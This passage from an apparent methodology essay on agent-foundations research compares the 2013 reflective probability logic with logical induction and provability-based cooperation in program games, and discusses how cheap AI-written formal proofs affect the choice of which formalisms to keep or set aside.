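- No program can compute the 2013 probabilities. A program can compute an inductor's prices, but not the deadlines by which they must be good. The limits on what programs can find out about provability cause the trouble in both cases.
- Some beliefs of the 2013 system had no support beyond themselves. An inductor's predictions can be self-confirming in the same way when two programs base their moves on them.

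The comparison leaves open whether the procrastination paradox, which affects the 2013 system, also affects agents that use an inductor. Eisenstat's theorem about these agents doesn't settle this because it excludes the goal of pressing a button at some time. This looks like the kind of question Duerr and Fischer describe, where either answer would be worth having.

The two formalisms make similar assumptions, since both need a consistent theory to start from, but they differ greatly in computation. The verdict is to adopt logical induction for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, and to set the 2013 logic aside without abandoning it. Keeping the logic available seems right because it still shows how nearly exact self-knowledge can be consistent. Kumar went back to it in 2023 to study cooperation.

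The researchers' timing also looks reasonable. Because no program could run the 2013 logic, it was, in Laudan's terms, worth pursuing but not yet worth accepting. Once they had a computable alternative in logical induction, they had much less reason to pursue the 2013 logic.

Researchers should still keep provability logic for program games, because proofs about the players are often available there and none of the rules based on an inductor's prices matches FairBot's reliable cooperation and full protection against defectors. Levine (2026) does this, explaining cooperation mainly through Löb's theorem and giving logical induction a secondary role. Simulation is a stronger competitor to proofs than logical induction is, and its supporters consider it more robust. The case for proofs is strongest when even a small chance of cooperating with a defector is unacceptable.

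### Signs of a bad decision

A formalism can seem to solve a problem only because nobody can state the problem in it. With reflective oracles, for example, there are no unpredictable successors, so the problem of trusting them doesn't arise. Demski did not mistake this for a solution. The usual sign of this mistake is that a well-known counterexample disappears from the new papers, or that a definition excludes it without comment.

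However, missing vocabulary doesn't prove that a formalism makes this mistake. The theory of bounded rational inductive agents has no term for what an unchosen option would have paid, yet these agents learn to take the $10 bill. The best check is to put the new agent in the old example and see what it does.

Researchers may also keep a framework because it still leads to new papers. One sign of this is that they keep proving theorems about the framework's own objects while the marks in a table like the one above stay the same. A single such theorem is harmless, like the proof that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. Kuhn thought that too much concern with useful problems could hold a science back, because scientists succeed by choosing problems close to the techniques they already have. It therefore makes more sense to review the list of jobs every few years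 than to judge every paper by it.

Asymptotic theorems are easily mistaken for guarantees about real programs. A reader can avoid this mistake by looking for an explicit bound and checking whether the theorem rules out any behavior in the near term. The guarantees for logical induction rule out none. Critch's theorem about FairBot has a similar gap because it doesn't say how large a proof-search budget is needed. Theorems about unlimited proof searches may not carry over to limited ones, and it is still unknown whether they do for PrudentBot with equal budgets.

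### What cheaper proofs change

Several steps of the procedure take less work now that AI models can write long formal proofs. Researchers can restate an old guarantee and test it instead of relying on what seems obvious. Duclaux and colleagues did this for program games and refuted the earlier claim about DIMCID. The reduced workload also makes it worthwhile to revisit more of the formalisms that researchers have set aside.

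Faster proof search would not affect Löb's theorem, because the theorem limits which proofs exist, however long they take to find. If PA is consistent, it has no proof of its own consistency for a faster search to find. Faster search also can't provide a computable bound on how long a logical inductor's prices take to converge. In Troll Bridge, an agent that is better at finding proofs would only be quicker to find the argument that keeps it off the bridge.

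When theorems are easy to prove, counting them also becomes a less reliable measure of progress, and researchers can more easily keep a framework going on papers alone. Levine asks which possible theorems are worth proving, and that question becomes harder to avoid when proofs take little effort.

The remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the intended one. In *Ten Misconceptions About Mathematics*, Crowe quotes the mathematician Reuben Hersh's argument that formalising a doubtful proof only replaces doubt about the proof with doubt about the coding. Proof assistants have largely answered this objection for the proof itself, but they can't check whether the code expresses the intended theorem. Levine imagines a tool that returns a correct proof of something weaker than the mathematician wanted.

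Definitions raise the same difficulty. Researchers could use Lean to confirm that a market is exploitable if it uses a logical inductor's limiting prices every day, but they would still have to decide whether gains that the trader may never receive should count as exploitation.
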